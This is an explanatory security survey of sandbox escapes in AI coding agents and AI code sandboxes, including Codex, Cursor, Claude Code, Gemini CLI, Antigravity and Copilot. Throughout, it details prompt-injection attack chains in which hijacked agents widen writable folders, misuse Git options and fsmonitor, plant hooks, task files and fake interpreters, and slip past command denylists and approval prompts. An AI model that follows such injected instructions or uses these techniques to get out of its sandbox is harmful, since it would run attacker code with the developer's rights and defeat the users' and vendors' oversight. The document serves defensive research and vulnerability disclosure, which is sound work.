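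Terrarium, an open-source project from the AI company Cohere, had two layers of isolation. The outer layer was a Docker container, according to Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution*. Inside it, Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, hosted a version of Python meant to be confined. The flaw, CVE-2026-5752, was in this inner layer. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that Terrarium gave the Python code a stand-in for the "document" object found on web pages. The stand-in was an ordinary JavaScript object, so it inherited from the parent that ordinary objects share. The confined code could follow that inheritance to reach Node.js's own functions and run system commands as root inside the container.

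The official description mentions root access on a "host process", which here means Node.js running inside the container. CERT/CC lists escape from the container only as a possibility, so the description and the score of 9.3 in OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) do not establish that the whole machine was compromised. Even without escaping, the attacker could read secrets in the container and contact databases on its network. Running Terrarium as an ordinary user would have been safer, since Sarai lists that precaution as a mitigation for two of the three runc flaws of November 2025.

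CERT/CC lists version 1.0.1 as the patched and final release, but the CVE record at GCVE lists that version as affected. Cohere has archived the project, so its users have good reason to switch to something else even if 1.0.1 is patched.

The Copilot attack did reach the host. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes the attack, which Lahav carried out for the data-security company Rubrik. Copilot refused to run code that inspected its surroundings, but usually ran the same code when Lahav disguised it as data for a speed test. He then found a startup script that ran as root and that his unprivileged account could edit, which gave him root access in the container. This gained him little at first, because the container had no internet access and he could not reach other users' sessions.

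The escape used a confused deputy, a service on the host that helped fetch container images. It ran as root and accepted requests without a password. Containers could reach it because of a risky network setting that Lahav calls "host-network exposure", and Action1's *CVE-2026-32193* likewise describes the attack as needing a container configured to use the host's network. The service stored settings under a name that the caller supplied. It used that name as a file path without checking it, and also copied it into the file without removing line breaks. Lahav used these mistakes and a symbolic link to write files on the host as root and then run programs there, without needing a kernel bug.

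Lahav found no other customer's containers on the host, so Microsoft's separation between customers held. But the host had an internet connection, which the container lacked. An attacker could use it to send prompts into the victim's Copilot session, which had the victim's access to email and files, and read the answers. The attack began when the victim uploaded a document with hidden instructions. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Lahav recorded the full demonstration, so he simulated the final connection to the attacker.

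Microsoft fixed the startup script in March 2026 and the host service in mid-April, and paid a bounty of $48,000. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32193* (2026) lists the flaw under Azure Kubernetes Service, with a score of 8.8. The vulnerable service was part of the infrastructure for several Microsoft products, so customers who never used Copilot were also exposed.

### What gVisor and microVMs change

Im advises never relying on containers alone where strong isolation matters. The alternatives put another kernel between the untrusted program and the host. Google's gVisor uses a program that imitates the Linux kernel, handling the container's system calls itself and making a much smaller set of requests to the real kernel. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel of its own, and Kata Containers gives each Kubernetes workload a separate microVM. Im says that gVisor, Kata and Amazon's microVM service all stop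 Copy Fail from reaching the host, because the workload no longer shares the host's page cache.

| Failure | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in runc | Can reach the host | Does not apply, though gVisor's own start-up program could have flaws | Reaches only the virtual machine, if runc runs inside it |
| Kernel bug such as Copy Fail | Can reach the host | Usually stopped | Reaches only the virtual machine's kernel |
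| Privileged mode | Gives access to the host | Mostly contained | Gives access only to the virtual machine |
| Writable host folder or exposed host service | Can reach the host | Can reach the host | Can reach the host |

gVisor adds work to each system call, which slows programs that open many small files, such as compilers and package managers. It also lacks some Linux features, so certain programs fail. A microVM runs ordinary Linux software more faithfully, but needs memory for a second kernel, time to start, and a processor that supports virtualisation. Both have bugs, but an attacker who takes over the inner kernel still needs another flaw, in gVisor or in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

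The table's last row matters most for coding tools, because a developer usually wants the agent's changes to appear in a folder on the host. Even Claude Cowork, an Anthropic desktop agent that runs in a virtual machine, shares folders with the host. In the Copilot attack, the host service did the damage in response to ordinary network requests, and it would have responded the same way to requests from a microVM that could reach it.

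## Codex, Cursor and Antigravity: tool arguments chosen by the agent

Chrome's browser process decides what a renderer may do before the renderer loads any web page, but coding tools have often set the limits separately for each command, partly from information that the agent supplies with it. A model acts by sending the program around it a tool call, which names a tool and gives it arguments, such as the text of a command, the folder to run it in or a word to search for. In the flaws below, these arguments described the job and also determined how tightly the program confined it, if at all. An attacker who had hijacked the model through prompt injection could therefore loosen the sandbox without attacking the mechanism that enforced it.

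### A writable folder named by the model

Every command runs in a working directory, the folder where it looks for files by default. An agent may need to choose this directory because a project can keep its website and server in separate subfolders, each with tests that must start in the right folder.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a folder named by the model as the sandbox's writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. Miggo's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), an AI-generated analysis, traces this to a single value that set both the command's location and the sandbox's boundary. The operating system enforced the boundary Codex gave it, but that boundary was wrong. A hijacked agent could then write files wherever the user could, although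 the separate block on network access still held.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) dates the advisory to 19 September of that year. Codex now finds the real location of the folder where the user started the session and sets the boundary from that, so the model can no longer move the boundary by naming a different folder.

Five months later, researchers reported the same mistake in Cursor. Ravia (2026), in *DuneSlide*, describes the flaw, CVE-2026-50548, for the network-security company Cato. Cursor 2.x ran shell commands in its sandbox by default without asking the user, and gave each command write access to its working directory. Normally this was the project folder, but the model could name another. An attack went like this:

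1. The developer makes a harmless request. To answer it, the agent reads a web search result, or a reply from a service connected to Cursor, that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The model follows them and proposes a command whose working directory is outside the project.
3. Cursor writes a Seatbelt profile for the command and adds that directory to the writable folders without checking it.
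4. The command, still inside its sandbox, overwrites the helper program that Cursor uses to start sandboxed commands.
5. Cursor uses the altered helper for the next command, which runs with no sandbox and with all of the developer's rights.

Besides the helper, Ravia lists shell startup files and the folder of programs that macOS launches at login as possible targets. Outsiders can't normally choose the working directory of a program on someone else's machine, which may be why nobody had treated this value as hostile input. The attack still depends on the model following the injected text, and Ravia gives no success rate.

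Cursor at first rejected the report but later fixed the flaw in version 3.0, along with a separate flaw in how it handled symbolic links. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* gives the release date as 2 April 2026, about two months before the flaws received CVE numbers. When the official record appeared in late June, CISA listed no known exploitation.

The Codex and Cursor flaws are more alike than their public records suggest. NVD classifies the Codex flaw as improper input validation, with a score of 8.6. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) classifies Cursor's as path traversal, in which a file path leads outside its permitted folder, with a score of 9.3 (Cato gives 9.8). The difference between the NVD and MITRE scores comes entirely from two assumptions in the Codex entry, that the attacker already has some privileges and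 that the user takes some part in the attack. Prompt injection works in much the same way against both tools, so the difference is little help in judging which flaw was more dangerous.

### A switch the model could set

OpenClaude is an open-source command-line agent that works with models from several providers. Its shell tool accepted an argument that switched the sandbox off. NVD's *CVE-2026-42074 Detail* explains that the model could set this argument in any call because it was in the tool's input schema, which describes the permitted arguments to the model. A separate setting controlled whether commands could run unsandboxed, and it allowed them to by default. A hijacked model could therefore run any command on the host.

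OpenClaude's own threat model classed the language model as untrusted, so the flaw contradicted the project's stated design. NVD scores it 9.3 and lists "Missing Authentication for Critical Function" among its weaknesses. GitLab published the advisory, *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), in May, and version 0.5.1 fixes the flaw.

In OpenClaude, according to the advisory, setting the argument was enough for it to take effect. The argument would have been reasonable if it were only a request. Claude Code's agent, for example, can ask to rerun a blocked command, but the request still has to pass the permission rules.

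### Commands judged by name

Coding tools keep lists of commands that they run without asking the user. In Codex, commands on a built-in list also ran outside the sandbox. Codex identified them by name, on the assumption that they were harmless whatever their arguments. One was `git show`, which displays a commit (a saved set of changes).

*GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) shows that the options of that command let the caller choose the text of its output and send it to a file instead of displaying it. A hijacked agent could therefore write any text to any file the user could change. Fogel, a researcher at Pillar, wrote to the project's Git configuration, which can name an outside program for comparing versions of a file. The next time the developer reviewed changes in the project, Git ran the attacker's program with the developer's full permissions.

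In Fogel's demonstration, a user asks Codex to help write a changelog and points it to documentation that contains the hidden instruction. Codex asks for approval before it runs a download command, which is not on the list. It runs the Git command without asking, and does so outside the sandbox, which would have restricted the command.

Staff at Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that refusal is probabilistic, so a model may decline nine times and comply on the tenth. A security boundary should be judged by that possibility of failure, because an attacker can plant the same text in many places and needs only one agent to follow it. The developer cannot know in advance which attempt will succeed.

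OpenAI accepted the report, rated it 8.6, the same as the working-directory flaw, and fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February 2026. The flaw has no CVE number, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the database of the security company Mend. *fix*, by the OpenAI developer viyatb-oai, lists the invocations that no longer run automatically. They include branch deletions, certain risky pushes to a shared repository, and Git commands with options that write to a file or override Git's configuration.

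Backslash Security, a company that tracks Codex releases, reports that version 0.128.0 in April stopped automatically approving Git commands that use an option to work in a different folder. Version 0.129.0 dealt with Windows commands that escaped the rules by being wrapped in a call to PowerShell, the Windows shell. Checking arguments is clearly better than checking names, but the list of bad arguments is itself a denylist, so someone has to keep finding what is missing from it.

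*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Cursor ran certain shell built-ins without approval, even when the user's allowlist was empty. A shell built-in is a command that the shell carries out itself, without starting another program. Cursor sent each command to a server that checked whether it was a real executable, and the server classified these built-ins as safe.

Some of these built-ins change environment variables, which are named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. One variable sets which program Git uses to display long output. A hijacked agent could set that variable to the attacker's program and then propose a Git command that lists the project's branches. The developer would see a familiar command and approve it, and Git would start the attacker's program. If the developer had already put Git on the allowlist, no prompt would appear. Lisichkin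 also found ways to use the built-ins without a second command, by writing to a startup file or running a program directly.

The security company Elttam had already shown in 2020 how environment variables could make common programming languages run an attacker's code. At that time, the attacker needed enough access to set the variables on the victim's machine, and someone with that access usually had easier options. An agent that follows instructions in a README removes that obstacle, because the README's author can get the agent to set the variables.

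Lisichkin reported the flaw, CVE-2026-22708, in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3. Cursor now asks the user about any command that the server cannot classify. The title of MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) is more exact than Lisichkin's description of the flaw as a sandbox bypass. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* likewise limits the flaw to the mode in which Cursor runs commands automatically from an allowlist. In that mode, Cursor failed to decide correctly which commands needed a person's approval. Cursor has since told users that its allowlist is "best-effort" and not a security guarantee.

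### A file search that ran before the checks

Google's Antigravity editor has a Secure Mode for cautious users. It restricts network access, prevents writing outside the workspace and runs commands in a sandbox. The editor also gives its agent native tools, which are built-in functions for tasks such as finding a file. Antigravity treated these tools as separate from shell commands and applied Secure Mode's limits only to the commands.

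*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Antigravity's file-finding tool passed the agent's search pattern unchecked to a command-line search program. Command-line programs treat text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of this program's options runs another program on every file it finds. A hijacked agent could create a file of commands in the workspace, which it had permission to do, and then execute the file by putting that option in the search pattern. This worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the strictest settings available.

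The standard defence against this mistake is to add a marker, which most command-line programs accept, that means "no more options after this point", so that whatever follows counts as plain data. Antigravity neither added the marker nor checked that the pattern looked like a file name. Google received the report on 7 January 2026 and marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February. CyberScoop also reported it as patched.

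Either repair would have fixed this vulnerability, but native tools would still have run before the sandbox's limits applied, so a similar mistake in another native tool could have the same result. Lisichkin therefore recommends isolating what the tools execute instead of sanitizing their arguments one at a time.

### How common the flaws are

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for such flaws across the whole market. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, they assumed that an attacker had already hijacked the model and asked what the tool would then let the model do. They checked products for the same few kinds of mistake and reported what they found to the vendors.

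| Type of flaw | Products | Reports | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 16 | 26 | 7 |
| File access | 15 | 43 | 9 |
| Sandbox escape | 5 | 13 | 1 |

In command injection, text that passes a tool's check as a permitted command makes the shell run a second command too. Claude Code and Amazon's coding tool Kiro each had four such reports, Cursor had three, Gemini CLI had two and Codex had one. Five of the seven CVE numbers in this category were reserved but not yet public at the time of the talk.

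Google's first fix for Gemini CLI's command check on Windows left a way around it. Before the fix, a bug made Gemini CLI always start the older Windows command shell, and its check then looked only at how a command began, so anything could follow a permitted beginning. After the fix, Gemini CLI used PowerShell's own parser to list every command in the text and compared each with the allowlist. But PowerShell is also a full programming language, and it can start a program by calling a function that the parser does not count as a command. When the text combined such a call with a harmless command, the check found only the harmless command and approved all of the text.

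The researchers note that most of these command and file flaws are also sandbox escapes, because tools usually run allowlisted commands outside the sandbox. The table's separate row for sandbox escapes therefore understates how often the sandbox failed to contain an agent.

These report counts don't rank the products. A tool may have more reports because the researchers spent longer on it or because it has more features to test. The slides do not describe how they chose the products or how many attempts failed. CVE counts are an even worse guide, because the larger vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers. The survey does establish that the mistakes recur across companies that wrote their checks independently. *GuardFall and ShellSieve* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a narrower test of open-source tools, in which the security company Adversa AI used decades-old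 shell quoting tricks to get past the command filters of 10 out of 11 agents.

Many users write their own denylists, and *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measured how effective these are. The study collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub project settings for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, an open-source agent. One project blocked six common commands that could display files of secret settings, but did not block a file-copying command that can also print a file to the screen.

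Chen and Lin defined failure in a way that did not require guessing what each denylist's author intended. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. They counted a denylist as blocking an operation incompletely if it stopped at least one command that performs the operation but allowed another with the same effect. For each operation, they divided the number of lists that blocked it incompletely by the number that blocked it at all.

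A system called ShellSieve searches for the missing commands. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, processes the documentation of each command on a standard Linux installation and proposes ways to use it for one of the seven operations. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox that contains specially marked files and checks what happened to them. If a proposal fails, ShellSieve returns the error to the model, which can revise the proposal up to five times. A command counts only if the test shows that it had the intended effect, which excludes the model's false claims about what a command can do. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

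Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command. Popular projects did somewhat better on four of the seven operations, but their failure rates were still above 44%. Chen and Lin tested three explanations:

- **Unfamiliarity:** Less widely used commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that the authors did not know about them.
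- **Versatility:** Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Authors may leave such commands off their lists because they need them for other work.
- **Hidden abilities:** The data contradicted this one. Most of the missed commands had the relevant ability in their short public documentation.

A typical list meant to block reading needed 217 more commands to be complete, and one meant to block writing needed 97. Lists meant to block permission changes needed only three more on average. The vendors' own lists also have gaps. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it sends these commands to a second model for review even if the user's allowlist would approve them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing tool that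 can start a shell, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

The study probably misses some bypasses, since the model cannot list every use of every command, and it leaves out network operations entirely. Chen and Lin also assume that if a list partly blocks an operation, its author wanted to block it completely, which pushes the percentages up. A developer who forbids deleting whole folders may not mind the agent deleting single files by other means, but the study would still count that list as a failure. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the repair figures, which show why adding entries is a poor strategy. The study also tested the lists alone. If a sandbox is also on, it still restricts commands that get past the list.

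### Fixing the limits before the model speaks

The fix for the working-directory flaws is to set the boundary when the session starts, based on something the user did, and to prevent later tool calls from widening it. The model can still choose a folder inside the boundary. The same rule applies to OpenClaude's switch, which belongs in the user's or administrator's settings. The model can request wider access, as long as someone else grants it.

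Commands are harder, because a tool cannot list in advance everything an agent will need to run. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy has to account for the exact command with its arguments, the folder and configuration it will use, and its possible side effects. Fogel sketches a check for dangerous Git options but warns that Git has many options, each of which would need an audit.

Such a check must also parse the arguments exactly as the program will. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that Claude Code blocked its agent from moving a file into its own settings folder, but allowed the same move when the command specified the destination differently. The agent could also rename the settings folder, edit the file inside it and change the name back.

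Limiting what a command can do avoids most of this interpretation. If the Git command runs inside the sandbox, the operating system blocks a forbidden write whichever option caused it. Codex's sandbox now makes the project's Git folder read-only, so a command run in the sandbox could not make the change in Fogel's demonstration. Rashidi describes a related proposal, YoloFS, which stages an agent's file changes and keeps snapshots so that mistakes can be corrected afterwards. Snapshots do not help once a secret has been read and has left the machine.

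### What the repairs cost in usefulness

A fixed boundary interferes with legitimate work that crosses it. For example, a developer who is changing a library and the application that uses it may keep them in separate folders. If the boundary includes only one folder, the agent has to ask before editing the other, unless the developer has added it in advance. Similarly, if the Git folder is read-only, the agent can edit the code but needs permission to commit it.

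The narrow check that OpenAI added for Git causes little disruption, because most everyday uses of Git's display commands don't write to files or override the configuration. Taking Git off the safe list altogether would be more secure, but Fogel concedes that it would add friction, and an agent may use Git dozens of times in a session. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that common harmless commands still run outside the sandbox without approval, so that Codex can get through ordinary engineering work quickly. For users who want less risk, OpenAI documents a stricter setting that automatically runs only read operations known to be safe.

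Lisichkin would abolish allowlists and let agents run anything inside an isolated environment. That removes both the lists and the approval prompts, but only for work that can be done entirely inside that environment. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman likewise advise running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which confines its native tools along with the shell.

More prompts don't necessarily make a tool safer either. Chen and Lin cite Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of approval requests, and conclude that approval has largely stopped working as a check. The figure alone doesn't show that, since most requests may well be harmless. But the developer in Lisichkin's attack on Cursor could have read the prompt carefully and still approved it, because it showed an ordinary Git command but not the dangerous setting.

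## Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI: project files that run outside the sandbox

An attacker who has hijacked an agent doesn't need to loosen the sandbox if the agent can write a file that some program on the host will run. Most coding sandboxes let the agent write almost anywhere in the project folder. Many files there contain programs or tell other software which programs to start, so they can take effect without anyone choosing to use them.

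### Files that start programs

Four kinds of file matter most here:

- An agent's settings file can define hooks, for instance one that runs at the beginning of every session.
- A task file tells a code editor how to build or test the project. VS Code can run a task as soon as the developer opens the folder.
- A Python virtual environment is a folder that holds one project's packages and its own Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code.
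- Git's configuration can name helper programs. A setting called fsmonitor, for example, names a program that tells Git which files have changed, so that Git doesn't have to check every file in a large project. Git may start that program whenever someone asks for the project's status.

Pillar published seven findings on 20 July 2026, and Cohen and colleagues sort the causes into four failure modes. Some sandboxes used denylists that omitted dangerous operating system features. Some treated project configuration as plain data when it was executable code. Some trusted a command by its name, as in Fogel's Git attack on Codex. Others let the agent reach a privileged host service, such as Docker. Four of the seven findings involve project files. Claude Code and Gemini CLI had flaws of the same kind outside Pillar's series.

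| Flaw | Who wrote the file | What read it | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: missing settings file | Code in the sandbox | Claude Code | The next launch |
| Claude Code: macOS path rules | Code in a neighbouring project's sandbox | Claude Code | The next launch in the targeted project |
| Cursor: hook file | The agent | Cursor's hook engine | The end of the agent's turn |
| Cursor: Python environment | The agent | The built-in Python extension | Opening or reloading the project, or creating an environment |
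| Cursor: Git data | The agent | The built-in Git extension | The extension's check of a new repository |
| Antigravity: task file | The agent | The editor's task runner | Reopening the project |
| Gemini CLI: folder trust | Whoever supplied the project files | Gemini CLI | The start of an unattended run |

### Claude Code's missing settings file

Claude Code keeps a project's settings in a folder called ".claude", which can hold a main settings file and a second one for local settings. Both can define hooks. On Linux, Claude Code let sandboxed commands write to this folder but used bubblewrap to make the local settings file read-only. As OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) explains, the main settings file had no protection if it did not exist when Claude Code started. The flaw, CVE-2026-25725, allowed the following attack:

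1. The developer starts Claude Code, with the sandbox on, in a project that has no main settings file.
2. Malicious code runs inside the sandbox. A hijacked agent might have proposed it, or it might be part of a package that the test suite loads.
3. The code creates the missing file and puts a hook in it.
4. The developer later restarts Claude Code, which reads the new file and runs the hook outside the sandbox, with the developer's full rights.

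Bubblewrap worked as Claude Code had configured it. The gap probably arose because bubblewrap makes a file read-only by mounting it that way in the sandboxed program's view of the disk, and it can't mount a file that doesn't exist. A vendor can avoid the problem by making the whole settings folder read-only or by blocking the file's name in advance.

Such an attack is hard to trace because the hook runs in a later session, when the agent may be doing something unrelated. It then runs again at every launch until someone notices it.

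Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, and installations that update themselves received the fix. The advisory of 6 February 2026 rates the flaw 7.7 under CVSS version 4, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) rates it 8.8 under version 3.1. Both scores are for an attack that requires some user involvement. Version 4 scores also reflect whether an attack depends on particular conditions, and the advisory says that this one does.

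A change to Codex contained a similar condition. According to its commit message, *feat*, Codex would make its own settings folder in the project read-only "if it exists". Codex may not have had the same vulnerability, since a new settings file is dangerous only if Codex later acts on it without the user's approval. But the condition suggests how easily a developer protecting existing files can overlook the ones an attacker could add.

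### A folder name that Claude Code read as a pattern

In July 2026 a researcher at the code-review company CodeAnt reported another way to plant a hook in Claude Code's settings. This time the settings file was on the protected list, but on macOS Claude Code could translate that list into the wrong Seatbelt rules.

The mistake involved wildcards. In many kinds of rule, an asterisk stands for any text, so one rule can cover many paths. But macOS also allows asterisks in folder names. According to Sood's *Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS*, Claude Code correctly looked up the project folder's real path and then treated any asterisks in it as wildcards.

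With certain folder names, this changed two rules. The rule that allowed writing now also covered neighbouring projects whose paths matched the pattern. The rule that protected settings files now applied only to paths with an extra settings folder in them, so it did not cover the neighbouring project's real settings file. Code in one project's sandbox could therefore plant a hook in another project's settings file, and Claude Code would run the hook when the developer next opened that project.

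The researcher, Sunder Singh, tested four folder names. Only the name changed across the first three tests, while the fourth targeted a neighbouring project with an unrelated name. With an ordinary name, the sandbox blocked any change to the neighbouring project. A second name widened the writing rule but left the protective rule intact, so the test command could create the neighbour's settings folder but not the settings file inside it. This test served as a control, showing that the sandbox was running and that the protective rule worked whenever it matched. With the other two names, the command wrote the file and the hook ran.

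Singh opened the targeted project with the shell tool disabled and no valid Anthropic login. The hook still ran before the model had produced any output, so even a model that always refused hostile instructions could not have stopped it.

The attack needs unusual circumstances. The developer must have trusted both projects, switched the sandbox on and let sandboxed commands run without approval, and the first project's folder must have the odd name. Standard macOS tools keep such names when they unpack an archive, so an attacker could send the project as a zip file. An ordinary Git clone would not create the name by itself. The sandboxed code could write only to projects under the same parent folder, but the hook had no such limit once it ran.

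Exploiting CVE-2026-25725 required much less, only a project without a main settings file, but Anthropic scored both flaws 7.7. Anthropic confirmed Singh's report within two days and paid a bounty on 4 August. Sood lists the fixed version as still to be determined. The proposed fix records whether each value is a real path or a pattern that a user wrote, so Claude Code doesn't have to infer this from the characters.

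### Hooks, Python and Git in Cursor

Cursor can read hooks written in Claude Code's format. Before version 3.0.0, it ran hook commands from the project's local Claude settings file without asking the user for approval. In the demonstration by Cohen and colleagues, the agent wrote a small script and a hook to start it at the end of the agent's turn. Cursor then ran the script outside the sandbox as soon as the agent finished its answer, without the developer having to restart or click anything.

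This attack doesn't require the agent, because a hostile project can already contain the file, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) gives the vulnerability a score of 8.5. Cohen and colleagues blame the way vendors add compatibility features. A vendor may protect its own settings folder but overlook a folder it reads for compatibility with another product. They recommend that Cursor either run hooks inside the sandbox or ask for approval, showing the command and the file it came from.

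The Python flaw came from Microsoft's Python extension, which Cursor includes. When a project opens, the extension looks for virtual environments and runs each interpreter it finds, outside the sandbox, to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3*, had the agent replace an interpreter with a script that ran the attacker's commands and then started the real interpreter. The extension still got the version, so the developer had no obvious sign of trouble.

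Blocking changes to the usual environment folders would not have fixed this, because the extension recognises an environment by the files inside it, whatever the folder is called. Lisichkin confirmed this with folders named "data_cache" and "build_output", and the extension ran the planted program in both. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2. The flaw received the number CVE-2026-73217 and a score of 7.7 on 11 August, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026).

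Cursor has had at least two flaws involving Git. Before version 2.5, a hijacked agent could write to a project's Git settings and hooks, a flaw that Intruder lists with a score of 9.9. The Git finding in Pillar's series concerned a rule that blocked writes to Git's configuration file only in its usual location, a folder called ".git". Git can also keep a repository's data in a folder with another name and leave a small pointer file in the usual place.

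Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, had the agent create a new repository of this kind and set fsmonitor to the attacker's program. Cursor's Git extension detected the repository and queried its status, which caused Git to start the program outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0. As two layers of defence, Cohen recommends that the sandbox follow Git's pointers to the data's actual location and that the extension turn fsmonitor off when it examines an untrusted repository.

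Security researchers knew about fsmonitor long before they tested coding agents. The 2022 advisory *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* describes how a malicious repository could attack people who use automated tools to collect Git data left exposed on web servers.

In September 2026, Francisco Rosales of the security company Manifold published GitSpawn, a set of eight ways to run code in seven coding agents through the same Git setting, fsmonitor. Four still worked at the time of publication, according to grith, a vendor that tested possible defences. In these attacks the hostile setting is already in the project, and the coding tool triggers it by running Git in the background. The project has to arrive as a zip file, on a shared drive or by some other route that copies Git's own folder, as Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other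 AI agents to hack* explains.

In grith's test, turning fsmonitor off for each Git command stopped the attack, but a protection that Git added in 2022 did not. According to grith, Claude Code, one of the affected agents, turns fsmonitor off on every call.

### Antigravity's task file

Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked writes outside the project. Inside it, they protected the ".git" folder and several sensitive files in ".vscode", where the editor keeps its settings, but not the task file. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7*, used a prompt injection to make the agent write a task that would run whenever the project opened. The agent also changed a setting so that the editor would run the task without the user's approval, and added a second file that gave the task another way to start.

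The task could not run until the user restarted Antigravity and reopened the project, so the injected text made the agent end its reply by politely asking the user to restart. The task then ran on the host with the user's full rights, even though Secure Mode was on.

Google judged the attack hard to carry out and did not patch it, as The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports. The need for a restart partly supports that judgment, but people restart their editors often, and the planted task can stay in place until they do.

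Cursor is also built on VS Code and had a related weakness that could be exploited without the agent. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature asks whether the user trusts a folder before it allows automatic tasks. Cursor ships with this feature off, according to Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025), so a stranger's project could run a task as soon as the developer opened it.

### Gemini CLI without a user present

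Some teams run coding agents unattended on build servers, often to review pull requests, which are proposed changes that may come from people outside the team. When a person starts Gemini CLI, it loads a project's settings only after they confirm that they trust the folder. In unattended runs, it used to trust every folder automatically.

An outsider could exploit this flaw by putting a settings file with harmful environment variables in the project. Gemini CLI loaded the file at startup, and the variables could make it run the attacker's commands without the attacker having to influence the model. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) scores the flaw at 10.0, the maximum. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) places the mistake in the part of Gemini CLI that launches the sandbox container, so the commands ran on the host before the sandbox existed.

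The advisory also covers a second flaw, which an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. In the mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the user's command allowlist, so an entry for one harmless command permitted any command.

Published severity scores for the trust flaw differ. The original advisory rates it 10.0 on version 3.1 of the CVSS scale, while INCIBE lists 7.8 on version 3 and 10.0 on version 4. CISA had no evidence of exploitation when the CVE record appeared in June, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537*.

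Google's fix, in version 0.39.1, makes unattended runs require explicit trust as well. Existing pipelines that relied on automatic trust stopped loading their project settings until someone changed the configuration, and others could fail silently because Gemini CLI had begun to enforce their allowlists. Maintainers can restore the old behaviour with a single setting. Google advises doing this only if the project's contributors are trusted, or after securing the pipeline against hostile content, but someone rushing to fix a build may ignore this advice.

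A coding tool has to ask whether the user trusts a folder before acting on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that in Cursor's command-line agent, a cloned project could run commands before the user answered, and could run them outside the sandbox even when the sandbox was on.

Users also have to understand what they allow when they trust a project. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how one keypress in Claude Code's trust dialog could let a cloned project run code without a sandbox. Codex now makes users review hooks separately, but Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project could still start a program through its Model Context Protocol settings, without a hook or further approval. A trusted project could also change where Claude Code looked for programs, so that the tool's automatic Git checks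 ran a file from the project instead of Git.

### How far the agent's reach extends

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the damage an agent can do "includes everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". The idea predates their series. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that the security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in the year. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber reported broadly similar recurring weaknesses in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

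The flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity support the claim. In each, the sandboxed process wrote only where the sandbox's rules allowed, and a program outside the sandbox then acted on what it wrote. The Gemini CLI flaw supports a slightly different point, because the attacker supplied the file and no agent wrote anything.

Taken literally, though, the claim also covers source code. A developer who asks an agent to write a program will normally run that program, often outside the sandbox, and no tool can prevent this and still be useful. Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs was never sandboxed at all. This is an overstatement, because the sandbox still stops the agent from changing the developer's other files directly, and the attacker has to wait for some other program to act.

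How the file comes to run also matters. A developer can read new source code before running it and knows that running it carries some risk, but has no chance to review a file that runs when a hook fires at the end of a turn or an extension tries out an interpreter. A vendor can reasonably promise that nothing the agent writes will run on the host until a person chooses to run it, and all of the Cursor flaws would have broken that promise.

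### Making the files read-only

The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from changing any file that other software runs automatically. This works well for the agent's own settings and hooks, which it rarely needs to edit. If a developer does want help with them, approving one prompt is a minor inconvenience.

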